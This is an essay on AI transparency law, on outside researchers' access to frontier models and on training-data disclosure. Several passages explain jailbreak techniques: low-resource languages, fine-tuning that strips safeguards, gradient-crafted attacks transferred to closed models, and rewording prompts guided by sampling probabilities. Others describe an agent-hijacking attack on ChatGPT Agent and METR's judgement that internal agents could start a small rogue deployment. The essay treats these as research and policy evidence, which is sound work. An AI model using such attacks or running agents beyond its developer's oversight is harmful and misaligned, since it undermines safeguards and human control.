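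Now suppose thieves copy the model's weights in February and nobody is hurt. Under all three state laws, the theft alone isn't a critical safety incident, so Heron doesn't have to report it as one. Under the EU's Code, Heron would have five days to make an initial report to the AI Office. A stolen model has none of the safeguards that Heron runs on its own servers, so the states would miss an early warning.

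The penalties also differ. If Heron illegally hid a bad test result, California could seek up to $1 million per violation, which is 0.05% of Heron's annual revenue. The EU could fine it up to 3% of revenue, or $60 million.

### No general right of research access

None of these laws gives a university researcher the right to study Heron's model. The three state laws require a large developer to explain how it uses outside evaluators and report the extent to which they took part, but it could truthfully report that none did. Under these state laws, giving a model to an outsider mainly for evaluation doesn't count as deployment, so early testing doesn't trigger a transparency report. This makes access easier to grant.

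The Illinois auditor gets access to documents, but the developer chooses the auditor and can impose strict confidentiality. In New York, a new state-backed centre at Binghamton University will independently evaluate advanced AI systems and help the regulator review companies' frameworks, according to The Paypers. The RAISE Act itself doesn't require developers to give the centre access to their models.

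The EU comes closest to requiring developers to give outside researchers access to their models. Article 92 of the AI Act lets the Commission evaluate a model, appoint independent experts to do so on its behalf and demand technical access, including to source code. But the Commission decides when to use this power and whom to appoint. The EU's Digital Services Act creates a broader right by giving approved researchers a route to data from the largest online platforms. The AI Act has no equivalent for foundation models, and neither it nor the state laws contain a safe harbour for researchers whose testing breaks a company's terms of service.

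### Could Washington override the states?

Because developers release their models nationwide, the three state laws have become what Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls a de facto national standard. That standard is fragile because Congress can override state law. Under one of its own clauses, SB 53 doesn't apply where federal law pre-empts it.

Congress has so far declined to block state AI laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed moratorium on them from a budget bill, and California passed SB 53 two months later. In December 2025 President Trump issued an executive order that told federal agencies to challenge state AI laws they considered too burdensome. According to IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*, the order's main tools are Justice Department lawsuits and cuts to federal broadband funding.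 The order also told the Federal Communications Commission to consider a national disclosure standard that would override conflicting state rules.

An executive order can't repeal a state law by itself. The administration would have to persuade a court that the law is unconstitutional or conflicts with federal law, or issue a regulation under powers Congress has already granted. Meanwhile, the states are preparing to enforce their laws. New York's attorney general announced an AI enforcement unit in November 2026.

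Federal legislation may be more likely next year. The bills before Congress in early December haven't passed, but Crowell & Moring's *New York Attorney General Establishes First-of-its-Kind AI Enforcement Unit* (2026) says that concern about AI has helped produce historic congressional majorities that promise action. The effect of a federal law on disclosure would depend largely on whether it set a minimum, which could leave Illinois's audits and New York's 72-hour deadline in place, or a maximum, which could eliminate both.

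The state laws also allow compliance with federal rules to replace compliance with some of their own requirements. California and New York can accept compliance with an equivalent federal rule on incident reporting. Illinois can accept federal compliance for its whole Act, but only if the federal rule includes audits at least roughly as strict as its own. The voluntary review process for new models that Trump created by executive order in June 2026 doesn't appear to meet that test. Latham & Watkins suggests that a later federal framework could meet it by adding audits, incident reports and risk assessments.

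### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). The accord is voluntary and unenforceable in court, though Trump called it "morally binding".

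Companies write many of their own promises under both SB 53 and the accord, but the main difference is enforcement. California's attorney general can seek a penalty if a large developer breaks a commitment in its SB 53 framework, while the consequences of breaking the same commitment under the accord are political. A signatory could make its promises about catastrophic risk enforceable by copying them into its California framework. Whether companies do this would be a reasonable test of how seriously they take the accord.

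## What can outside researchers find when they are given access?

Bommasani and colleagues argue that outsiders bring scale, diversity and independence. Thousands of people are willing to test AI models for risks, far more than any developer employs or hires as contractors. They live in more places and work in more fields than a developer's staff, so they notice failures that the staff wouldn't think to look for. The public also has more reason to believe outsiders, because they have no commercial ties to the developer, while its own testers depend on it for their jobs.

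*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) documents many flaws that outsiders have found in models on the market. Some researchers got past safeguards by writing in languages with little training data, a gap that a mostly English-speaking team could easily miss. Others showed that customers could remove the safeguards, undetected, by training a model further through the developer's own paid service. It's unclear how many of these flaws the developers already knew about. What else outsiders could find depends largely on how much of the system a developer lets them see.

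### What each level of access can show

Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, sort access by how much of the system an evaluator can reach. An evaluator might, for example, want to know whether a particular model could help somebody break into a hospital's network.

With black-box access, where a researcher can only query the model, one usable attack plan is enough to show that the model can produce such plans. A refusal proves much less. Suppose she sends 10,000 varied requests and the model refuses every one. The highest failure rate p that is still plausible, at the usual 95% confidence level, comes from:

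(1 − p)^10,000 = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 0.0003

So the model might still comply about once in every 3,300 attempts. If people made a million such requests a day, it would produce about 300 attack plans. Even this estimate assumes that the researcher's requests resemble theirs, but a determined attacker looks for wording that nobody has tested.

Querying also doesn't let a researcher test the parts of a product separately. She may not know whether the model refused her request or a separate filter blocked it. The difference matters if the model is stolen, because the stolen copy wouldn't have the filter.

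Grey-box access adds some internal information, such as the model's sampling probabilities. A language model writes by giving every possible next word (or piece of a word) a probability and then choosing among the likely ones. Two refusals can look identical even though the model had a 40% chance of complying in one case and almost none in the other. A researcher who sees the probabilities can tell which request almost worked and reword it step by step until the model complies. She still won't know what inside the model made it nearly comply.

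If the developer lets an outside researcher fine-tune the model, meaning train it further on her own examples, she can look for abilities that it has learned but doesn't normally show. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, and Casper and colleagues cite several studies in which fine-tuning on a small number of harmful examples almost entirely undid this training. Fine-tuning is therefore a good test of what someone could do with stolen weights or a fine-tuning service, though it's a poor guide to what ordinary users will get from the model as sold.

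White-box access covers the weights and everything the model computes as it works, including gradients, which measure how a small change in the input would change the output. (Casper and colleagues count fine-tuning as white-box access too, although some developers sell it separately.) Researchers can use gradients to search for jailbreaks with much less guesswork. They found several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 by calculating them on freely downloadable models and then trying them on the closed ones. Such attacks can look like gibberish, so a person typing prompts would almost never find them.

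Inspecting a model's internals can also provide evidence that it lacks a flaw, which is hard to show by querying it. Casper and colleagues give the example of a model that might pander to its users' politics. If no classifier can predict from the model's internal activity whether a user is conservative or liberal, the model probably isn't adjusting its answers to the user's politics. In principle, researchers could look for hacking knowledge the same way. But these methods were imperfect in 2024, and nobody had worked out how to analyse a large model thoroughly.

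To find out why the model has a flaw, or whether the developer knew about it, a researcher needs source code, training data, internal test results and help from staff, which Casper and colleagues call outside-the-box access. Researchers who examined widely used training datasets found child abuse images that earlier checks had missed. In the hospital example, documents might show that internal testing revealed the danger and that a manager approved the release anyway. Documents can't replace tests of the model, though, because the developer's staff may have misunderstood or misreported how it behaves.

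*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that querying should be the minimum level of access, because the results reflect how the product behaves, the method works on any kind of model, and the risk of leaks is lower than with deeper access. This is compatible with Casper and colleagues' view that querying alone isn't enough. In practice, a rule that promises "access" without specifying the level is risky, because companies have an interest in offering the minimum. In 2021, while lobbying on a draft of the EU's AI Act, Google claimed that there would always be better ways to check a system than direct access to its source code, and gave input-output testing as an example. Casper and colleagues call this claim unsubstantiated.

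A developer can reduce the risk of leaks by letting evaluators run their own analyses on its servers without copying the weights. It can also bring them on site, as nuclear facilities do with international inspectors.

Even researchers with deep access are limited by immature testing methods. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how humans might lose control of AI, says that evaluators can often learn little from test results about behaviour outside the settings tested. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, adds that results become less reliable when evaluators test a system of interacting agents instead of a single model.

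### Flaws in an agent, and risks inside four companies

In July 2025 a team from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer on the user's behalf. OpenAI had given the team early access, which helped the team understand the system's design before attacking the released version. The team found two previously unknown security flaws, according to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025).

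The team first thought that OpenAI's other protections made the flaws useless to an attacker. It then combined the flaws with agent hijacking, in which an attacker plants instructions that the agent mistakes for legitimate ones. The combined attack worked about half the time. It could have let an attacker control the computer systems the agent could access in that session and impersonate the user on websites they had logged into.

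This supports the case for diversity, since it took experts in both conventional security and AI agents to see that two apparently harmless flaws were dangerous. However, the account comes from OpenAI, and companies are more likely to publicize collaborations that went well.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) studied the AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally between 16 February and 16 March. The public can't test these agents. Each company gave METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought (the reasoning a model writes out as it works). The companies also supplied non-public information about how they used and monitored these models. METR wrote a private report for each company and asked which non-public facts it could reveal. It then published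 a joint report, which the companies had no right to approve.

METR investigated whether AI agents could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running on their own without human knowledge or permission. It assessed the agents' means (what harmful actions they could take), motive (whether they might attempt them) and opportunity (whether the companies' safeguards would let them succeed). METR concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small rogue deployment, but couldn't have made it highly robust against security and monitoring. It expected the robustness of the rogue deployments agents could start to increase substantially within months.

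METR's conclusion is a judgement about what agents could have done, not a finding that they did it. It still gave readers information they couldn't have got from system cards, because it depended on how four rival companies monitored their own agents.

### Permission to test

Most researchers will never get such an invitation. They can use the public version of a model, but in 2024 the terms of service of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and others prohibited much of the testing that exposes safety flaws. Longpre and colleagues report that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney all suspended accounts during public-interest research, Midjourney most often. An artist who investigated plagiarism by Midjourney's image generator repeatedly lost access without warning or explanation. Losing an account without a refund can cost a researcher hundreds of dollars, and bans on credit cards and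 email addresses make it hard to open a new one.

The threat of a ban also affects what people study. Some researchers choose milder tests than they think the risk warrants, or share their findings only with close contacts. This evidence comes from informal discussions among Longpre's co-authors and their colleagues, which left out anyone the terms had already deterred, so it may understate the problem.

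Invited researchers often don't have enough time. After OpenAI's agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026, three outside researchers went to OpenAI to investigate. They had two days on site at first, and later visits brought the total to six, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). They had so much material to review that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's.

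Longpre and colleagues propose a safe harbour to protect uninvited researchers. A company would promise not to sue anyone who follows its published rules for good-faith research. It would also make reasonable efforts not to penalize their accounts, either by letting a university or another trusted body approve researchers in advance or offering a transparent appeal after a suspension. In return, researchers would test only permitted systems, avoid harming users, report flaws promptly and keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days.

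Criminals could claim to be researchers. This is a fairly small problem for lawsuits, because a court can look at what the person did, and someone who sold a jailbreak instead of reporting it would lose protection from lawsuits. Account bans are harder, because a company has to decide whether to block suspicious requests as they arrive. A research account with weaker restrictions would also be worth stealing. Approving researchers in advance solves much of this, but it could exclude people without a university affiliation, who are part of the diversity that makes outside researchers useful.

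Another difficulty is who decides what counts as good faith. In 2024, Meta and Anthropic reserved "final and sole discretion" over this in their safe harbours for security research. Longpre and colleagues reject this because a researcher whose findings embarrassed a company would then depend on that company to decide whether the research was done in good faith.

A company's promise to researchers doesn't bind prosecutors. The US Justice Department adopted a policy in 2022 against charging good-faith security researchers. CyberScoop reports that HackerOne, which runs bug-reporting programmes for other companies, has pressed the department to clarify how the policy applies to AI.

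Developers have been slow to adopt the proposal. In March 2024 more than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter calling for a safe harbour. According to Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research*, none of the seven developers that Longpre and colleagues examined offered comprehensive protection. OpenAI extended its safe harbour to academic research on model safety after reading a draft of the Longpre paper, although the exact scope remained ambiguous. This still appears to be the clearest case of a major developer acting on the proposal.

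HackerOne (2026) published a standard safe harbour for AI research in January. Companies that adopt it promise not to sue researchers, and they agree to grant limited exemptions from their terms of service and to support researchers if third parties take legal action against them. The announcement lists Anthropic among HackerOne's customers but doesn't name any AI developer that has adopted the standard.

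Developers can permit outside testing without waiting for a law. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) suggests that they put explicit testing permissions on their websites and promise not to retaliate against people who find flaws. Some already welcome reports. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (2025), a study of AI vendors' disclosure policies, quotes Anthropic as actively seeking reports on model safety. However, inviting reports doesn't by itself give researchers permission to look for flaws.

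### One flaw, many companies

The same jailbreak often works on several companies' models. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 12 systems for reporting such flaws, run by developers, security organizations and incident databases. Only three accepted anonymous reports. The forms ranged from 7 to 53 fields and used different categories for the same kinds of harm.

Recipients of a flaw report generally don't pass it on to other affected companies by default. A conscientious researcher may therefore have to notify a dozen organizations separately, which could take a day or more, according to *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026).

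FLARE-AI is a system for reporting flaws in AI, including safety flaws as well as conventional security vulnerabilities. Someone reporting a flaw answers at least six questions and sees others only if they are relevant. The system then produces a standard file that software at any organization can read, and the reporter chooses who should receive it. If the flaw involves child sexual abuse material, the system directs the reporter to the authorities instead of accepting the material, because handling it can be a crime.

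When FLARE-AI launched in July 2026, it was a demonstration that could deliver reports to only a few organizations. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google contributed to its development, but that doesn't commit them to fixing the flaws people report. Distributing reports more widely also means that more people learn about a flaw before every affected company has dealt with it.

### Evaluators and the developer's goodwill

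An evaluator who needs a company's permission has a reason to stay on good terms with it. METR disclosed how this affected its own exercise. Each company could withdraw silently until it approved the release of its non-public information. Companies could also redact that information, and METR mentioned a redaction only when it judged the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions. METR sometimes left out unflattering claims that it couldn't solidly defend and didn't consider central. It accepts no payment for risk assessments, but it accepts access and free model use from developers.

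Letting companies withdraw without disclosing it is the most serious of these concessions. xAI isn't in the report, and readers can't tell whether it dropped out, declined or was never invited.

In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI promised a stronger form of access for embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a company with access similar to an employee's. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made the commitment on 12 September, and Sam Altman of OpenAI pledged to match it. The companies then had to negotiate the details. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that both had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, out of concern for trade secrets, and that Anthropic later became more flexible.

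Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR on 15 October, and OpenAI signed agreements with four evaluators on 16 November. The terms vary considerably:

| Evaluator and company | Task | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Assess risks, incidents and company practices | Anthropic can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR can publicly challenge |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | Review the chemical and biological weapons chapter of a risk report | Needs Anthropic's approval to publish |
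| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Assess whether models could covertly work against their developer, and whether safeguards would detect it | Lasts four months; can publish what employees say only if OpenAI confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently |
| METR at OpenAI | Look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Narrower than the assessment METR proposed |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Check the quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Lasts six weeks; can't publish results about internal-only models |
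| Goodfire at OpenAI | Analyse model internals during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, though it will publish some findings |

METR's terms at Anthropic address much of the objection. Six METR employees have office space, company hardware and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, and Anthropic can't veto their findings. They can't access customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic compares the arrangement to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, but admits the comparison is imperfect. The biggest difference is that a bank doesn't choose its examiner.

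Anthropic named Accenture as its first embedded evaluator and will pay for the work directly, although the two companies already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*.

OpenAI's arrangements fall well short of the "employee-like access" that Altman promised. OpenAI's announcement, quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, offers access to source code, training data, monitoring systems and discussions with staff, depending on what each evaluation needs. But none of the evaluators can see OpenAI's internal Slack messages, and Apollo must involve OpenAI before speaking substantively with any employee the company hasn't pre-approved. Sydney Von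 Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, says in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that such conversations are valuable because employees "help you find your blind spots". OpenAI replies that embedded evaluation has no established standards yet, that evaluators can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen these relationships.

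In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Zvi Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements as useful work by credible organizations that OpenAI invited voluntarily. He notes that none of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. A formal audit could do that, but these are research projects with scopes that OpenAI agreed to in advance.

The pledges leave both companies free to choose their evaluators and to end the programmes. They also do little to increase the number and diversity of people testing the models. A few embedded teams can study a model much more deeply than thousands of people typing prompts, but they can't replace that broader group, so researchers outside these arrangements still need a safe harbour.

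### A legal right to data

Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act takes some of these decisions away from companies. It applies to online platforms and search engines that the European Commission has designated as very large, meaning they have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Approved researchers can get internal data from these services to study systemic risks in the EU, such as the spread of illegal content or threats to elections, and to judge whether the companies' countermeasures work.

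To qualify, a researcher must belong to a research organization, be independent of commercial interests and disclose who funds the work. The application has to show that the data is necessary and proportionate to the research and that the researcher can keep it secure. The researcher must also commit to publishing the results free of charge.

The Digital Services Coordinator, a national regulator in the country where the platform has its EU base, decides whether to approve an application. For many of the largest platforms, that country is Ireland. A researcher can also apply through her own country's coordinator, which makes an initial assessment. If the application succeeds, the coordinator in the platform's country sends the platform a formal request. The platform then has 15 days to ask for changes, which it can do only if it doesn't have the data or if access would seriously endanger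 security or confidential information, including trade secrets. If it asks for changes, it must propose an alternative, and the coordinator decides whether to accept it.

A separate provision covers data that is already public on the platform. It doesn't require a coordinator's approval or a university affiliation, so nonprofit groups can use it too.

Researchers have been able to use the procedure for internal data since 29 October 2025, when the Commission's detailed rules took effect. The most visible enforcement so far has concerned public data. In October 2025 the Commission preliminarily found that Meta and TikTok had made access too burdensome for researchers. In December it fined X €120 million, partly because X's terms of service prohibited eligible researchers from collecting public data independently. The fine also covered misleading verification badges and an inadequate advertising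 archive, so the penalty for obstructing researchers alone is unclear. AI developers' terms of service restrict research in a similar way, but no regulator has an equivalent power to penalize them.

Article 40 covers an AI model only where it forms part of a designated platform or search engine. Extending its right of access to all foundation models would be reasonable, but the law would have to specify the level of access, because a right to query a model would add little to what any paying customer can do. Compliance would also cost developers more than it costs platforms, which can often meet a request by handing over a dataset. A developer might have to keep an old version of a model running for months and supply computing power for the researcher's experiments.

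## Does public information help people protect their interests?

Most people will never test a model for flaws or apply for a platform's internal data, so they depend on what developers publish. Published information could help each person choose which AI products to use. It could also help citizens, journalists and legislators argue about AI and act together. Bommasani and colleagues mention these benefits together, saying that transparency supports better decisions by consumers, the public and policymakers. But the two uses require different information and fail for different reasons.

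The case for individual choice is that people want different things and no regulator knows them all. An author may refuse to use a model trained on pirated books, while a parent may care most about how a chatbot talks to teenagers. Disclosure lets both act on their own priorities without anyone imposing one answer on everyone. It can also help customers who never read it, because a company may improve its product for everyone if enough careful customers switch.

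The case for collective action is that people can't opt out of many of AI's effects by choosing another product. A translator who has never opened ChatGPT can still lose clients to it, and a patient whose hospital records an attacker steals had no say in which model the attacker used. Suppose that a model's misuse would cost her $10,000, that the model has 500 million users, and that the damage falls in proportion to the number of users. If she cancels her own account, she saves herself:

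$10,000 ÷ 500,000,000 = $0.00002

She would do better to campaign for a rule that binds the developer. Such a campaign can work even if very few people read the documents, because one journalist who understands a safety report can explain it to a million readers. But those readers still have to win a political argument, and the public is divided. In a 2023 survey of 1,500 Californians that Bommasani and colleagues cite, 48% were worried or pessimistic about generative AI and 38% were optimistic or excited.

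### The action cycle

Archon Fung, Mary Graham and David Weil studied 18 disclosure policies in *Full Disclosure* (2007) and described how a successful one works. They call the process the action cycle:

1. A company publishes information.
2. Users notice it and understand it.
3. Users change what they buy or do.
4. The company notices the change and works out the reason for it.
5. The company improves its product or conduct in the way the policy intended.

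The losses at each step compound. If 10% of customers see a disclosure, 30% of those understand it and 20% of those switch, the company loses 0.6% of its customers. The company may not notice such a small change, let alone connect it with the disclosure.

Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy*, describe three places where the cycle is likely to break for AI. One is that people may not understand the information, as with American home loans, where borrowers face 50 different disclosure forms. Another is that they may have no alternative, because most large developers train on as much of the internet as they can get. For example, a customer who objects to a model trained on copyrighted news may find that every model that writes well about news was also trained on it.

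Companies may also respond in a way that helps nobody. When US law began requiring labels for sesame, an allergen, more foods listed sesame as an ingredient, since listing it unnecessarily is less risky for a company than leaving it out. Similarly, an AI developer can state that its training data "may include" almost anything.

Disclosure works better when people can act on it. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) states that the company may train on ChatGPT conversations and that users can opt out, so someone who objects to the practice can refuse it and keep using the product. It also names OpenAI's web crawler, GPTBot, so website owners can tell it to stay away. Neither option does much for people whose details appear on websites they don't control.

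### What happened with food labels and loan forms

Food labels are the best-known attempt to change people's behaviour through disclosure, and they have some effect. *A Meta-Analysis of Food Labeling Effects on Consumer Diet Behaviors and Industry Practices* (Shangguan et al., 2019) combined the results of 60 studies. Labels reduced energy intake by 6.6% and total fat intake by 10.6%, and increased vegetable intake by 13.5%. For someone who eats 2,000 calories a day, 6.6% is about 130 calories. Manufacturers responded too, most sharply by cutting trans fat, although only a few of the studies measured this.

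The law professors Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider are much more pessimistic. In *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure* they argue that most people neither understand nor use the information companies must give them. Individual disclosures are too long and complicated, but simplifying each one wouldn't be enough, because people receive too many to pay attention to them all.

Both findings can be true because food labels are unusually easy to use. The label is on the packet when the shopper decides, it has a standard format, the competing products are on the same shelf, and the shopper will be back next week. A mortgage borrower has none of these advantages: she makes a complicated decision a few times in her life and may not discover a mistake for years.

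Most AI disclosures are closer to mortgage disclosures. Developers post them on pages that few customers visit, in formats that vary by company. They cover matters, such as training data, that customers can't judge from using the product. A few facts would fit on a label, such as whether a chatbot trains on its users' conversations by default, but a summary of trillions of words of training data would not.

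### California's training-data law

California's AB 2013 is the clearest test so far of whether a disclosure law can inform the public about AI. Legislators introduced it in January 2024. Shen and colleagues trace its history through the committees, where it took on more aims. The Assembly's consumer protection committee argued that Californians couldn't make informed purchases without knowing what data had gone into a product. A Senate committee hoped the law would also reduce bias, false answers, and privacy and copyright problems. The California Labor Federation wanted workers to know about the data behind systems that might evaluate them.

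Meanwhile, opponents complained about vague terms and the loss of trade secrets. Legislators responded by replacing "a description" of the datasets with "a high-level summary" and by letting developers give the size of their datasets in general ranges. So the law ended up with more purposes but required less specific information.

The law took effect on 1 January 2026 and covers generative AI systems that developers have released or substantially modified since the start of 2022. It isn't limited to large companies. Section 3111 of the California Civil Code lists twelve items that the summary must include:

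- Origin: the sources or owners of the datasets, whether the developer bought or licensed them, and when it collected the data.
- Contents: the number and types of data points, and whether the datasets include intellectual property, personal information or aggregate consumer information.
- Use: how the datasets serve the system's purpose, how the developer cleaned or changed them, when it first used them, and whether it used synthetic data, meaning data that an AI system generated.

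OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* is about 250 words long and covers all the company's systems. It lists the sources as publicly available data, data from partners, users and human trainers, and synthetic data. The datasets contain "trillions of tokens" (a token is a word, part of a word, or a comparable piece of an image or recording). Some of the data "may be protected by copyright" and some "may include personal information".

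Google also posted a brief statement covering services from advertising to YouTube to Gemini. According to Shen and colleagues, it is more direct than OpenAI's on one point, since Google admits that some datasets include personal or aggregate consumer information.

Anthropic posted the most detailed document of the three and explained more about how it collects and processes data. But as the law firm Goodwin points out in *California's AB 2013 Takes Effect* (2026), neither Anthropic nor OpenAI identified a single specific dataset. (xAI sued to block the law.)

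Tyler Johnston, in *Why is Anthropic's training data disclosure AI-generated?*, goes through Anthropic's answers one by one. The accusation in his title rests on an AI-text detector and the document's style, but his criticisms of the content are easier to check:

- Anthropic described its datasets as containing "billions of tokens". Meta trained its 2024 model Llama 3 on 15 trillion, or 15,000 billion, so "billions" gives almost no idea of the size.
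- For the dates when it collected public data, Anthropic referred readers to its system cards. Johnston checked the card for Claude Opus 4.7 and didn't find the period there.
- Asked whether the data includes aggregate consumer information, Anthropic replied that it may, to the extent that such information is present in its sources. This would be true of any dataset.

The document also contains nothing specific about books. Anthropic downloaded more than seven million pirated copies in 2021 and 2022, then bought and scanned millions of printed books in 2024, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 412 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2026). It trained on some of these copies and kept others without training on them. The public learned this from a lawsuit. The AB 2013 document discloses only that Anthropic's data "may include" material in which other people hold rights.

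OpenAI revealed more in Europe, where it had to fill in the Commission's template. Its summary for GPT-6 Astra is seven pages long. OpenAI ticked boxes for more than 10 trillion tokens of text, more than a billion images, and more than a million hours each of audio and video. It named one public dataset (the web archive Common Crawl) and three of its own earlier models that had generated synthetic data.

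This suggests that a standard form gets better answers than a general request for a summary, even from the same company. But where the form asks for the most relevant domain names, OpenAI lists only kinds of website, such as patent repositories and government resources. Its dates are also confusing. OpenAI reported in California that it began collecting data in about 2018, but in Europe it gave a crawling period that starts in about March 2013, more than two years before the company existed. The earlier date may refer to pages that somebody else archived, but readers can't tell from what OpenAI disclosed.

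### "Was my data used?"

Shen and colleagues use the term specification gap for the difference between what a disclosure law is supposed to achieve and what the required information makes possible. They match common goals with the least information that would serve them. Comparing some of their examples with AB 2013 shows how little the law can do for an individual:

| What a person wants to know | What would answer the question | Does AB 2013 require it? |
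|---|---|---|
| Does the training data include any personal information? | A general statement from the developer | Yes |
| Does it include my own details or work? | A membership query | No |
| Does it represent people like me? | A large random sample, or the full dataset | No |
| Did the model train on the questions in its own tests? | A membership query for the test questions | No |
| Did the people who labelled the data get fair pay? | Details of the workers and their pay | No |

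A membership query lets someone submit a document, a photograph or a piece of text and learn whether the training data includes it. Suppose thieves steal a patient's hospital records and post them online, where a developer's crawler collects them. She could learn from OpenAI's California summary that some of its training data may include personal information, but she needs to know whether it includes her records. Shen and colleagues find that no current policy requires developers to answer that question.

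Some lawyers think California's consumer privacy law, the CCPA, already helps people protect their interests. Researchers at UCLA and USC used it to ask OpenAI, Meta, Microsoft and other companies for their own personal data, including training data. None of the replies addressed the training data, according to the NYU Engelberg Center's *Tech Policy Experts at NYU, UCLA, and USC Call On CPPA*, which urges the state's privacy regulator to confirm that people have a right to it.

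*My CCPA Dialog With OpenAI* (Breunig, 2023) describes one such attempt. OpenAI told Breunig it had searched its training data for his "verified personal data", though he had never supplied any. He couldn't tell whether the company had searched for "Drew Breunig", for his legal first name, Peter, or not at all. He knew his personal web pages were in Common Crawl.

California came close to giving copyright owners a membership query. Under AB 412, the owner of a registered work could have asked a developer whether it had trained on the work, and the developer would have had 30 days to search its datasets and reply. The search would have had to catch altered copies, such as a cropped photograph. An owner who got no answer could have sued for $1,000 for each day of delay, although the bill's author had agreed to give developers another 30 days to correct a violation.

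OpenAI's copyright counsel told legislators not to require this kind of disclosure, as Wu (2025) reports in *OpenAI Urges Lawmakers to Drop Copyright Focus*. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group that often criticizes large technology companies, also opposed the bill, arguing that only the largest developers could afford to comply and that more than 100 copyright lawsuits were already dealing with the problem (EFF, 2026). In one of those lawsuits, a court let authors inspect OpenAI's training data, but an illustrator who can't afford a lawyer can't get access that way. A Senate committee held the bill on 13 August 2026, according to the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 412* (2026). Even if it had passed, the patient couldn't have used it, because nobody registers the copyright in a medical record.

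Membership queries are also harder to answer than they sound. Suppose the patient's record reads "admitted with pneumonia on 3 March" and the dataset has "pneumonia, adm. 3/3". A search for the exact words finds nothing, so the developer could give her the wrong answer in good faith. A looser search would find thousands of other patients.

She can't settle the question by questioning the model either. A model may have learned from her record without repeating it. Shen and colleagues also cite experiments in which models reproduced passages word for word without having trained on them, so even a perfect match wouldn't prove that the record was in the data. To query the model, she would also have to send her medical details to the company she suspects of misusing them.

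Some developers may not know whether a particular work is in their training data. The California Senate Privacy, Digital Technologies, and Consumer Protection Committee's *AB 412 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2026) quotes research that found many companies don't document their training data even internally, for fear of finding personal information or copyrighted material. A law that required a searchable record would make them find out. I think this is the best argument for a membership query, even an imperfect one.

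### Readers who can use the details

Disclosure can help people who never read it if somebody else does. Many people benefit from the analysts who read company accounts, for example, without reading the accounts themselves. Shen and colleagues recommend writing data disclosures for intermediaries such as journalists, academics and nonprofits, who can turn a technical document into advice or a news story. This is a good reply to Ben-Shahar and Schneider, whose evidence is mostly about ordinary readers.

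Johnston's article shows both the value of intermediaries and their limits. He compared Anthropic's answers with the statute, the system card and court records, which hardly any customer would do. But mostly he could only report what was missing. An expert can simplify a detailed document for the public, but can't recover details that the developer left out. The summary that AB 2013 requires is short enough for consumers, but they don't read it, and it is too vague to be useful to the experts who do. A better law would require a short standard label for customers and a much fuller document for specialists.

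Intermediaries matter even more for collective decisions. A legislator considering a rule on training data needs to know how common patient records are in datasets and how well developers filter them out, not whether one particular patient's record is included. A researcher with a good sample could tell her.

### Effects after release

People may want to know about training data, but they also need to know who uses AI, what they use it for and what happens as a result. These were among the subjects on which developers disclosed least in the 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index, and Wan and colleagues don't expect market forces to improve disclosure.

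Anthropic's Economic Index is one of the more useful voluntary efforts. Its first edition, *Which Economic Tasks are Performed with AI?* (Handa, Tamkin and colleagues, 2025), used an automated system to match about four million Claude conversations with a US government list of the tasks in each occupation. Software development and writing together accounted for nearly half of all use. In about 36% of occupations, people used Claude for at least a quarter of the tasks. Claude appeared to do the task for the user in 43% of conversations and to help the user do or learn something in the other 57%.

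A translator could use such figures to see whether clients are handing over whole translations or only checking their own drafts, and a college could use them to revise its courses. But the figures describe what people ask Claude to do, not whether anyone lost a job because of it. They also cover only one company's customers, and that company decides what to measure and when to publish. To study job losses, economists would need comparable data from several developers to check against employment records. The California, New York and Illinois frontier laws don't require developers to publish usage data.

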